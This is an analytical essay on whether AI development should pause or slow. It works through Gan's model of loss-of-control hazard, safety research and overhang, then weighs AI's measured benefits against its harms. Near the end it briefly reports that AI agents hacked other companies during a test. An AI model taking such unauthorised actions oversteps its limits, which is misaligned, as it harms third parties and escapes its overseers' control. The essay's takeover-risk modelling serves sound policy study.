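The argument from other large risks is mainly a good reason to build advanced AI eventually. Delaying it by a few years would do little harm compared with giving it up forever, unless the other risks are both large and imminent.

Competition with rivals can be a reason to build first if the winner would gain lasting power over everyone else. Whether a lead of a few months would be enough to gain such power depends largely on recursive self-improvement. In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up AI research so much that half of the capability gained over 18 months comes in the last three. A country four months ahead could then briefly be far more powerful than its rivals. If progress stays steady, rivals catch up before the leader can do much with its advantage, so coming first matters less.

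A leader that wants to stay first can still slow down somewhat. Suppose its rival is 24 months from a critical level of capability and the leader is four months ahead. The leader needs 20 months at full speed, so it can work at five-sixths of that speed and arrive no later than the rival. If the rival is only eight months away and the lead is still four months, the leader can work at half speed. A given lead therefore allows a greater slowdown close to the critical level, when safety researchers also have the most informative models to study. If the rival depends on copying the leader, the rival would slow down too, and the leader could slow down further.

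Defenders likewise need to stay only far enough ahead of attackers to have time for repairs. Going faster does not help them if they already find more weaknesses than they can fix.

The case for building as fast as possible requires much stronger assumptions. The rival would have to be about level with the leader, certain to race no matter what the leader did, and able to turn a very small lead into permanent control. The leader would also have to be able to control what it built, despite leaving itself as little time as possible to learn how.

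The research argument therefore holds for a developer with less careful rivals close behind, if those rivals would not slow down when it did and would adopt the safety methods it discovers. Such a developer may reduce the danger by continuing to build, but it would have to use its lead for safety research. At full speed, it would reach the dangerous systems sooner than its rivals would, and with less time to prepare for them.

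## How much safety a pause buys

A developer with a lead over its competitors can use that lead to pause, which gives safety researchers extra months to work with existing models. How much safer this makes people depends on what the researchers learn and on how dangerous it is to keep those models running in the meantime.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, compares a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, with its safety range, the set of systems it could build and use safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Safety research widens the range, testing and forecasting show the developer how close the frontier is to the edge, and restraint keeps the frontier from crossing it. Carlsmith compares developers to explorers in a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The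 explorers have a weak flashlight for finding the slime and a lamp that melts it harmlessly, but they must also be able to stand still until it has melted.

In Carlsmith's terms, a pause helps only if the safety range keeps growing while the frontier stands still. People who make the research argument expect that growth to stop once researchers have learned what they can from current models. Comparing the safety range with the frontier doesn't settle whether they are right. It also doesn't measure how much risk a pause removes, because it divides AI into safe and unsafe, although Carlsmith acknowledges that the danger is a matter of degree.

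### Time with each model

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to the research argument by considering a race that makes AI development twice as fast. Labs would then replace each model twice as soon, so researchers would have half as long to study it or use it as an assistant. Researchers should therefore expect to know less about safety at every level of capability.

Their reply holds even if stronger models make research more productive. Suppose three successive models each stay at the frontier for 12 months, and researchers learn one unit of useful knowledge a month from the first, two from the second and three from the third. When the fourth model arrives, they have 12 + 24 + 36 = 72 units. If development went twice as fast, each model would stay at the frontier for only six months, and researchers would have 36 units from studying the same three models.

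A pause differs from a general slowdown because it adds time with only one model. In the example, a 12-month pause adds 12 units if it comes during the first model's year and 36 if it comes during the third model's year. If researchers have nothing left to learn from the first model, an early pause adds nothing. The research argument is therefore much stronger against an early pause than against slower development in general.

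Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research measures danger, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. A bad test result is useful only if the developer can stop, which is harder in a race. A race can therefore waste existing safety research.

Many remedies for AI risk do not depend on alignment research. Even aligned AI could lead to domination by whoever controls it or to a war to stop a rival from getting it, and companies and governments might gradually hand over power to AI systems because their competitors do. Dealing with these dangers largely requires laws, treaties and institutions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that such work is slow, especially in democracies, where public debate ideally comes before legislation, and that a race encourages secrecy, which makes debate difficult. They concede that AI can help, since there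 is some evidence that current language models improve political deliberation. Even if alignment researchers learned nothing during a pause, it could still reduce the risk if governments used the time to develop these laws, treaties and institutions.

### A model of research and danger

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines these considerations in one mathematical model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, follows a single lab through a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over the period.

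The lab's computing power, *K*, doubles every six months. The lab divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, these get 45, 50 and 5 percent. If *x* is the share for capability research, capability rises at the rate

*F*′ = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*).

Here *φ*(*F*) is the productivity of capability research when the lab's best model has capability *F*. It rises tenfold over the period because AI helps build better AI. The square root means four times as much computing power makes research only twice as fast.

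Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows at the rate

*S*′ = *σ*(*F*) × *y*(*s*).

In this equation, *σ*(*F*) is how much researchers learn in a month from a model of capability *F*, and *y*(*s*) adjusts that amount for *s*, the share of the lab's computing power they get. Half of the usual learning needs none of this computing power, because researchers learn it by watching models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share. If the lab gave safety research all its computing power, which is 20 times the usual share, researchers would learn only about 2.7 times as fast.

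Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>.

The first term in the brackets, *h*(*F*), is the danger of operating a model of capability *F*, which might act against its developers at any time, so this danger adds up month by month. The second term is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far the lab advances, so going half as fast for twice as long carries the same total danger. Each additional 0.69 of safety knowledge, *S*, halves both dangers.

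A pause suspends the danger of advancing, but the danger of operating the current model continues. A slowdown leaves the total danger of advancing unchanged and adds months of danger from operating models. Slowing down can therefore make a catastrophe more likely unless researchers use those months well. In one of Gan's cases, the lab cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of its computing power, which lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

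### What a year's pause does in the scenario

The numbers in Gan's model describe a scenario and are not estimates. The main ones come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The example assumes that the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. It also assumes that strict outside assessment of each company's risk, with a government-set limit, would lower that chance to about 40 percent. Gan also cites lower figures from other sources. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent.

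Gan assumes that most of the danger comes late. Capability passes the halfway mark only in month 15, and three quarters of the danger comes after that. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, a rate that would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.

The chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, so a 75 percent chance corresponds to a total of 1.386. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power does not grow, reduces the chance to 40 percent, and calculates that each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard to achieve this. The model provides no evidence that a pause would reduce the risk to 40 percent, because Gan chose the research productivity to produce that figure.

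In this calculation, the benefit comes from research that reduces the later hazard. After 12 months of such research, 35.6 percent of that hazard remains, so it falls from 1.386 to 0.493. Operating the existing model during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

If researchers learn nothing during the pause, the first model's operating hazard of 0.00235 a month adds 0.028 over 12 months. This raises the total hazard to 1.414 and the chance of catastrophe to about 75.7 percent. In this scenario, the increase in the chance of catastrophe is less than one percentage point, compared with a 35-point reduction from a productive year.

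The same method works for other cases. If researchers learn at a rate *m* during a pause of *t* months, the total hazard becomes

*H* = 1.386 × *e*<sup>−*mt*</sup> + 0.00235 × (1 − *e*<sup>−*mt*</sup>) / *m*.

In Gan's scenario, *m* is 0.086. When *m* is zero, the second term is 0.00235 × *t*. The next table shows the chance of catastrophe for pauses of different lengths, with everything outside the pause unchanged.

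| Length of pause | Researchers learn nothing | They learn half as fast as in the scenario | They learn as fast as in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 75.4% | 66% | 57% |
| 12 months | 75.7% | 57% | 40% |
| 24 months | 76.4% | 41% | 18% |

An early pause lowers the risk if research removes more than about 0.17 percent of later hazard a month, a fiftieth of the scenario's figure. The threshold is this low because the first model is nearly harmless compared with the later ones. If the first model were ten times as dangerous to operate, a year's pause without research progress would raise the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent, and a year's pause with productive research would lower it to 49 percent instead of 40.

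If the risk is much lower to begin with, a pause reduces it by fewer percentage points. For example, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 10 percent and research is as productive as in the scenario, a year's pause lowers it to about 4 percent.

The last row of the table may be too optimistic, because in the formula the 24th month of research removes the same share of the remaining hazard as the first. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith expects researchers to make the easiest discoveries early, which would make the first few years of a pause the most valuable. He also argues that time would still matter if AI systems did most of the research.

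### Keeping both a risk limit and a deadline

Gan asks when a government can keep two promises: that the monthly risk will stay within a set limit, and that the country's labs will not fall too far behind where they would otherwise have been. In the scenario, the hazard may not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and the lab must reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it otherwise would. At full speed, the lab would exceed the risk limit from about month 13.

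The final model is the hardest to make safe enough. Without any safety knowledge, its operating hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. At the scenario's productivity, and with all the lab's computing power, they need 2.9 months for each halving and therefore at least 17.2 months in all. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. It could thus manage with less productive research, but only down to a point:

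minimum productivity = 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 of the scenario's figure.

If research were only half as productive as in the scenario, learning enough would take more than 34 months, and the government could not keep both promises with any combination of pauses and slowdowns. It would have to accept more risk or a longer delay.

Even 0.57 is not enough in practice, because that figure holds only if the lab gives safety research all its computing power for the whole 30 months, which leaves none for building anything. Gan therefore constructs a workable policy called "learn-then-replay". The lab puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, then develops its models on the original schedule, one year late. Since its computing power has quadrupled by then, the lab needs only 12.5 percent of it to match the pace that used to take 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent goes to safety research.

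This policy keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the scenario. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that level and 2 percent at the scenario's own productivity. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a policy that keeps both promises nor shown that none exists.

This safety requires customers to go without AI services until the takeoff period ends in month 30, which makes the policy much harsher than a pause that leaves existing models in use. Gan estimates that customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as in the scenario, the lab could learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its computing power. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent, but the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent instead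 of 2.

A limit on monthly hazard can still allow a high total risk. A lab that stayed exactly at the limit of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would run a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does so well because its hazard is far below the limit most of the time. If research is weak, a limit can even increase total risk. When research is a quarter as productive as in the scenario and the risk at full speed is still 75 percent, a lab that slows down just enough to obey the limit finishes so late that its total risk rises by 20 percentage points.

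Both promises depend on how productive research is. Nobody knows this, and the government has to make the promises before it finds out. It does not need an exact figure, but it needs good evidence that research is not much less productive than the policy requires.

### Pausing now or later

Gan's model also gives the research argument an exact form. Supporters of the argument can say that a later pause is better because researchers will have better models to study, and perhaps AI systems that do much of the research. But if researchers wait, the models that labs build in the meantime do not benefit from what an earlier pause would have taught. A later pause also leaves a more dangerous model running while researchers work. For two pauses of the same length, Gan shows that the later one leaves less risk only if

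extra hazard removed after the later pause > hazard left in place by waiting + extra hazard during the pause itself.

The left side is large if research becomes much more productive. It is also large if early discoveries soon stop applying, since a later discovery has less time to become obsolete before the most dangerous models arrive.

Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause. During the pause, the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research, which makes learning 2.16 times as fast as usual. The lab then follows its original schedule a year late. The table's second column shows the share of a discovery's value that survives from the start of the takeoff period to its end. The chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent in every case.

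| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

If early discoveries keep their value, even a threefold rise in research productivity does not justify delaying the pause, because an immediate pause already removes almost 90 percent of the hazard and leaves little for better research to remove. Delaying is noticeably better only when research improves and early discoveries lose value, and its advantage over an immediate pause is then three percentage points. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, that advantage is about six points.

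These cases all assume that research on the first model is fairly productive, which contradicts a strong version of the research argument. Gan's formula can also be used without that assumption. The following figures compare an immediate pause with one in month 15, when capability is halfway up the scale, and assume that all knowledge keeps its value. If research is equally productive on both dates, the immediate pause leaves a 15 percent risk and the later one 51 percent. If researchers can learn nothing from the first model, the immediate pause leaves 75.7 percent and the later one still leaves 51 percent. The two pauses leave the same risk when early research is about 31 percent as productive as later research.

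So in this comparison, the research argument is right about timing only if today's models are at least three times worse for safety research than later ones. Researchers can study emergent misalignment and copied cheating in small models, which suggests that early research is often useful. Problems such as the behaviour of large groups of skilled agents make a better case for a later pause.

Waiting for the ideal moment to pause is risky in this scenario because so much happens near the end. Under Gan's basic assumptions, that productivity stays constant and all knowledge lasts, a pause with extra safety research stops reducing the risk after month 16.7. By then, the current model is too dangerous to keep running while researchers work, and little development remains for their research to make safer. A developer who plans a "surgical pause" just before the danger becomes serious could miss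 the right time by a month or two.

A limit on monthly risk narrows the choice further. For the last row of the table, with a limit of 0.15 a month (three times the scenario's), a 12-month pause works only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the lab pauses earlier, researchers do not learn enough during the pause to make the final models safe, and if it pauses later, it has already broken the limit. Under the scenario's own limit, no 12-month pause works, because even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months.

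Carlsmith would prefer that developers meet a safety standard before each new stage of AI development, with regulators weighing the costs and benefits of further delay as they go. He thinks it is misleading to picture restraint as one long pause followed by a return to the old race. Safety would then not depend entirely on the timing of a single pause, and a slowdown at the end could use what researchers had learned from the latest models. But a good safety argument would have to be able to meet the standard at each stage, or the requirement would become an indefinite ban.

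### A sudden jump after the pause

A pause could end in the sudden jump in capabilities that Belrose feared, because factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding better training methods while training is halted. When the pause ends, developers can use the new chips and methods all at once. They might pass quickly through several levels of capability that researchers would otherwise have studied one by one, and society would have to adapt to all the changes together. People often call this unused progress an overhang. Carlsmith and the AI Futures Project list it among the dangers of restraint.

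The overhang could be large. In Gan's scenario, the lab's computing power quadruples in a year. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued through a year's pause, the same chips would do the work of 2.8 times as many. Together, the two trends would give developers about 11 times as much effective computing power as before the pause. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers need computing power for experiments. AI systems could, however, speed up the search for better methods.

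To isolate the jump, Gan models a lab that pauses for 12 months at the start, learns nothing about safety, and then goes back to spending half of its now much larger computing power on capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent. The pause itself adds 0.028 to the hazard, but the lab then moves faster through the later levels and spends less time operating each dangerous model, which removes 0.201. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the model the lab keeps running is by then too dangerous.

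Belrose would have good reason to reject this result. Gan assumes that the danger of advancing depends only on the distance covered, so a jump is no more dangerous than the same progress in small steps. Belrose worries that a jump is more dangerous because nobody has time to notice and correct mistakes. Gan acknowledges that the risk could rise if danger grows faster than speed. In the scenario, the lab passes through the upper half of the capability scale about 35 to 40 percent faster after the pause than it otherwise would. If the extra speed made advancing only about 25 percent more dangerous overall, the benefit of the jump would disappear.

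But a lab that could jump ahead after a pause does not have to. Learn-then-replay works because computing power grows during the pause. The lab returns to its old pace with an eighth of its computing power and can use the rest for safety research, and the growth that Belrose feared then makes development safer. If better methods had also made each chip 2.8 times as effective, the lab would need about 4 percent of its computing power to keep to the old pace.

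This works only if the restrictions continue after the pause. Without them, a lab will probably use all its computing power for capability research, especially if competitors do. A law that expires on a fixed date could therefore lead to a jump in capabilities, which lawmakers could prevent by replacing the halt with a limit on the pace. Carlsmith suggests that limits on computing power could become stricter over time to offset better methods. He thinks restrictions on computing power could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but probably not for decades. Using the estimate of an eight-month halving time, he calculates that a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

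### What the model leaves out

In Gan's model, safety research may achieve nothing and its results may become obsolete, but it never does harm. But Belrose feared that researchers in a pause would adopt plausible but false theories, and confidence in a bad safety method could make people more careless. In the model, research would then lower *S*, or developers would greatly overestimate *S*. The calculation that a wasted year loses less than one percentage point does not cover this case, because it assumes that nobody acts on false reassurance.

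Safety and capability research also overlap more than the division of computing power into three shares implies. A better way to make a model follow instructions, for example, may also make it more capable. Gan tries a version in which a fifth of the computing power spent on safety also advances capability. In that version, a year's pause with extra safety research lowers the risk by 49 percentage points instead of 55. In both cases, the pause begins soon after the start, and the lab resumes at full power afterwards.

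In the model, the only catastrophe is a loss of control, and the danger ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. The danger could end there if controllable AI of this kind can help to align its successors. The model leaves out deliberate misuse, war between countries, the gradual transfer of power that concerns Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and anything governments might do with extra time. Including these would strengthen the case for a pause if laws and agreements progressed in the meantime, but weaken it if the pause let a more dangerous government take the lead.

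In the model, computing power grows at the same rate whatever the government does. In reality, companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train new AI systems, which would reduce both the overhang and the computing power available for safety research. If the government instead limited the share of computing power that a lab could use for capability research, the lab might buy more chips to make up for it.

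The largest omission is competition, since the model has only one lab, which follows the pace set for it. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three labs that choose their own pace. Each gains commercially from being first but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. They finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that set the best common pace for all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 percent. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. These figures rest on the same invented scenario, but they suggest that a pause by a single lab would achieve much less than the tables above imply.

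Growing computing power also makes a pause between countries harder to sustain. In an example from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the trailing country at first needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. If it secretly broke a joint pause after two years, it would need less than six months because it would have far more computing power. The leader would have less time to discover the violation and respond, so monitoring has to improve as the pause goes on. Both countries in the example have reason to keep the agreement until about month 19. If both also commit to safety research that the other side can verify, the agreement lasts until about month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost month 32.

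## Whether AI's benefits already exceed its harms

A person can oppose pausing AI development without disputing any claim about safety research. If AI already does far more good than harm and the chance of catastrophe is negligible, a pause for extra months of research would deprive users of benefits while adding little protection.

### Huang, his opponents and the economists

Jensen Huang of Nvidia is probably the best-known defender of this view. In September 2026 he put the chance of doomsday at zero percent, but only for the roughly four years up to 2030. Fortune reports that he also called concerns about AI safety legitimate. He objected to public predictions of doom as unscientific, and a few days later he called them hurtful (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*).

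Huang is less clear about how fast companies should develop AI than about whether people should fear it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), quoting the Guardian, reports that he told AI companies at the Dreamforce conference to "run as fast as you can" and to hold back products until they know them to be safe. On CBS he said he wanted the industry to go as fast as it can, "but not faster than we should". Supporters of pacing would accept that condition, but they disagree with him about who should decide what is too fast. He would leave that decision to the companies, subject to existing law. Holding back products would not prevent every accident, since OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test.

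Huang, whose company has become the world's most valuable by selling AI chips, suspects his opponents of ulterior motives and says they want relief from laws that already apply to them. The investor Michael Burry thinks their warnings serve as hype before they sell shares to the public. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, believes companies talk about extinction to avoid discussing actual harms such as autonomous weapons. Her position shows that a person can dismiss talk of doomsday without thinking AI does more good than harm.

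The best scholarly support for the benefits argument comes from economists who measure what AI is worth. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University expects "massive productivity gains and a lot more wealth", as Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* He also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workhelix, a company that advises businesses on AI. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that the gains will be very large. They disagree about the size of the benefits, which doesn't settle whether those benefits justify a risk of catastrophe.

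### What chatbots are worth to their users

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures miss most of the benefit. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) instead estimated consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500, chosen at random for each person.

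From the answers, the researchers drew a curve showing what share of users would keep their AI tools at each price. The area under the curve up to $500 gives the average value, which was $124.50 a month. With 115 million users aged 18 to 64, the yearly total is

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion.

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the American consumer surplus from generative AI at $183 billion in July 2026. The same calculation for July 2025 gave $116 billion, far more than the $14.2 billion the paper estimates consumers worldwide spent on these tools in 2025.

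A small group of enthusiasts accounts for most of this value. Half of the users in March would have given up AI for a month for $11.40 or less. If everyone valued it at that amount, the yearly total would be only about $16 billion. Another 12 percent refused even $500, and the calculation treats $500 as their limit. If their true average were $1,000, the overall average would rise by about $60 a month, and the yearly total by almost half.

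Respondents knew that nobody would take their chatbots away, so some may have overstated how much money they would need to give them up. On the other hand, a month without AI may be easier to bear than a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they did not attempt a full accounting of AI's effects on welfare. They left out companies' profits, the loss of expertise, what they call "digital addiction" and any change in the pace of scientific discovery. Their estimate is good evidence that many people benefit a lot from AI, but it can't show whether the benefits to society as a whole exceed the harms.

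### From more code to more profit

Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, so their output should show early whether AI makes workers more productive. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many current developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

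Developers who used every generation of AI coding tool, from automatic code completion to agents that work alone, made about 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to a program). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (finished versions that users can install). The researchers also found that the number of new apps had risen in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps had not.

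Some developers may have adopted AI just as a busy period began, which would exaggerate its effect. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23 percent, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the increase.

The gains shrink on the way to users because people still have to review, combine and publish what AI writes. Demirer and colleagues modelled each stage of this work as a mixture of what arrives from the stage before, *U*, and human effort, *H*. If both equal 1 before AI arrives, their best-fitting values give

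output = (0.75 × *U*<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25 × *H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If *H* stays at 1, output at any one stage can rise by at most 59 percent, however large *U* becomes. With the formula applied at each of the five stages between lines of code and releases, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent. The agents have raised releases by more than that because they also help with the later stages, and future agents may take over more of that work.

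Company profits show a similar gap. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between May and June 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. But only 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6 percent called the effect significant and put it at 5 percent of profit or more. These are respondents' own impressions, and people may overrate a tool that makes their day more pleasant. Competition could also pass the gains on to customers, who would then benefit even if profits stayed flat.

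Economists disagree about how much of this will appear in national statistics. Acemoglu calculates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, by less than 0.66 percent over ten years, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, even this small gain would be worth as much as $200 billion a year by the end of that period. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas sees the first signs of a larger gain in revised data from early 2026 but does not consider them conclusive.

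### Medicine and science

Some of AI's clearest benefits come from specialised systems that a pause on frontier models would not affect. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of an AI system that only reads mammograms, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. The result is impressive, although finding more cancers does not always save more lives, because some would never have caused harm.

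AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes, is similarly specialised. It has predicted about 200 million structures, which biologists can look up instead of spending months determining one in a laboratory. Discoveries by general-purpose models, especially in mathematics, are more relevant to the argument against a pause, because stronger models might make more of them. The practical value of these discoveries is harder to estimate, since a theorem may have no use for decades.

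### Young workers

The best-documented harm may be to people looking for their first jobs. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll data to compare occupations where AI can do much of the work with those where it can do little. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the first group and grew about 10 percent in the second. Their employment in the first group is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the second (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

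The researchers do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies, and it appears mainly where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

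By contrast, Statistics Canada found little sign that AI was responsible for young Canadians' increasing trouble getting hired, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). AI may affect the two labour markets differently, or something else may explain part of the American gap. It seems reasonable to count some loss of entry-level jobs as a present harm in the United States, but not the whole 19 percent.

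### Security, elections and unintended actions

Other harms are hard to quantify. Britain's cybersecurity agency has reported more attacks by people using AI, though nobody knows how many would have happened without it. OpenAI's hacking incident did little damage, but Sam Altman called it a "wake-up call" for the industry.

AI's mistakes about elections can affect many people, each only slightly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 12 percent of American adults had used AI to find out how to vote or planned to. That is roughly 30 million people, so if 1 percent of them got a wrong answer, about 300,000 would be misinformed. Many would find the mistake in time, but a few might miss a deadline and be unable to vote. Chatbots could also help people vote who would otherwise have given up on understanding the rules, so the net effect could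 be positive.

### What fits on one scale

Comparing AI's benefits with its harms requires a common unit, usually money. Some of the evidence is easy to convert into money, but some can hardly be converted at all.

| Effect | What people can count | Difficulty in turning it into money |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of chatbots | Payment that users would accept to do without them | Leaves out effects on everyone else |
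| Faster programming | Commits, releases and downloads | The value of an extra release is unknown |
| Better cancer screening | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Needs an estimate of lives saved and a price for a life |
| Fewer jobs for young people | Employment gap between occupations | The cause is uncertain, and a bad start can hurt a career for years |
| Wrong answers about voting | People misinformed | A lost vote has no accepted price |
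| Unauthorised hacking by agents | Incidents and repair costs | The main importance is as a warning of worse incidents |

Measuring benefits and harms in money also hides who gains and who loses. An experienced programmer may get most of the benefit while a graduate who can't find a job suffers much of the harm. Adding their gains and losses together assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, even if nobody compensates the loser.

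Even so, among the effects that have a price, AI's benefits exceed its harms in the United States. If AI had eliminated the jobs of a million young Americans earning $50,000 a year, and none of them had found other work, their lost wages would total $50 billion, compared with a consumer surplus of $183 billion. The first premise of the benefits argument is therefore probably true for now, unless the harms without a price are very large.

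### Total benefits and added benefits

Even if AI's benefits already exceed its harms, that does not settle whether to pause development, because existing models would stay in use. The researchers asked how much users would need to be paid to give up *all* their AI tools, but the loss from a pause depends on what new models would add.

The survey data allow a rough calculation. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value per user rose from $98 to $124.50 a month, and the number of users grew from 98.8 to 115.3 million. Following a method that Nguyen describes, the growth in yearly surplus divides as follows:

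- higher value per user: 98.8 million × $26.50 × 12 = about $31 billion
- more users: 16.5 million × $98 × 12 = about $19 billion
- both together: 16.5 million × $26.50 × 12 = about $5 billion

Many of the new users would presumably have come even during a pause, because friends and employers would have kept introducing people to existing models. Some of the higher value may also come from users who have learned to use the same tools better. But better models probably attracted some users too, so new models could have added more or less than $31 billion. Total growth from July 2025 to July 2026 was $67 billion. Even if new models caused all of it, they added only 37 percent of the surplus that Americans get from AI.

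From March to July 2026, the average value per user fell slightly, even though labs kept releasing stronger models. Newer users may value AI less than early users and so lower the average, and a change this small could be chance. Still, the decline is some evidence against the claim that ordinary users urgently need the next model.

Evidence from programmers gives a better reason to want new models. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, within three weeks of its release in 2025. The tool's effect on their output declined and then levelled off while it ran on Opus 4 and then Opus 4.1, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 arrived. Because these developers had all started at about the same time, the researchers attribute the jump mainly to the better model. If development had paused just before Opus 4.5, the developers would have missed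 that gain in commits, though the missed gain in finished software would have been much smaller.

Companies could benefit much more from the AI models they already have. In McKinsey's survey, 44 percent of respondents said their organisations were using AI across the enterprise on a large scale. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, the companies that profit most redesign their work around AI instead of adding it to old routines. Companies could make these changes during a pause in AI development.

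A pause in AI development would leave most present harms in place. Employers could still use existing models instead of hiring graduates, and criminals could still use them to break into computers. People who support a pause because of these harms would need other policies to reduce them.

### Why a clean record says little about rare catastrophes

AI has not caused a catastrophe so far, and people sometimes treat this as evidence that it won't. The evidence is very weak if the danger is rare. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about four years ago. If the chance of catastrophe had been 0.1 percent in each of those years, the chance of getting through all four safely would have been

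0.999<sup>4</sup> = 99.6 percent.

Four years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year, four years would pass safely about 99.6 percent of the time. Even at 10 percent a year, they would pass safely 66 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, four safe years rule out only yearly risks above about 53 percent, and ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 safe years. If the catastrophe were extinction, anyone alive to check the record would find that it hadn't happened, however high the risk had been.

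A chance of 0.1 percent sounds small, but the possible loss is enormous. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million a year.

That is about an eighth of the number of people who die worldwide in an ordinary year. Nobody would die of this cause in 999 years out of 1,000, so yearly tallies of benefits and harms would almost always leave it out. The 0.1 percent is only an example, and the true figure could be far lower or higher.

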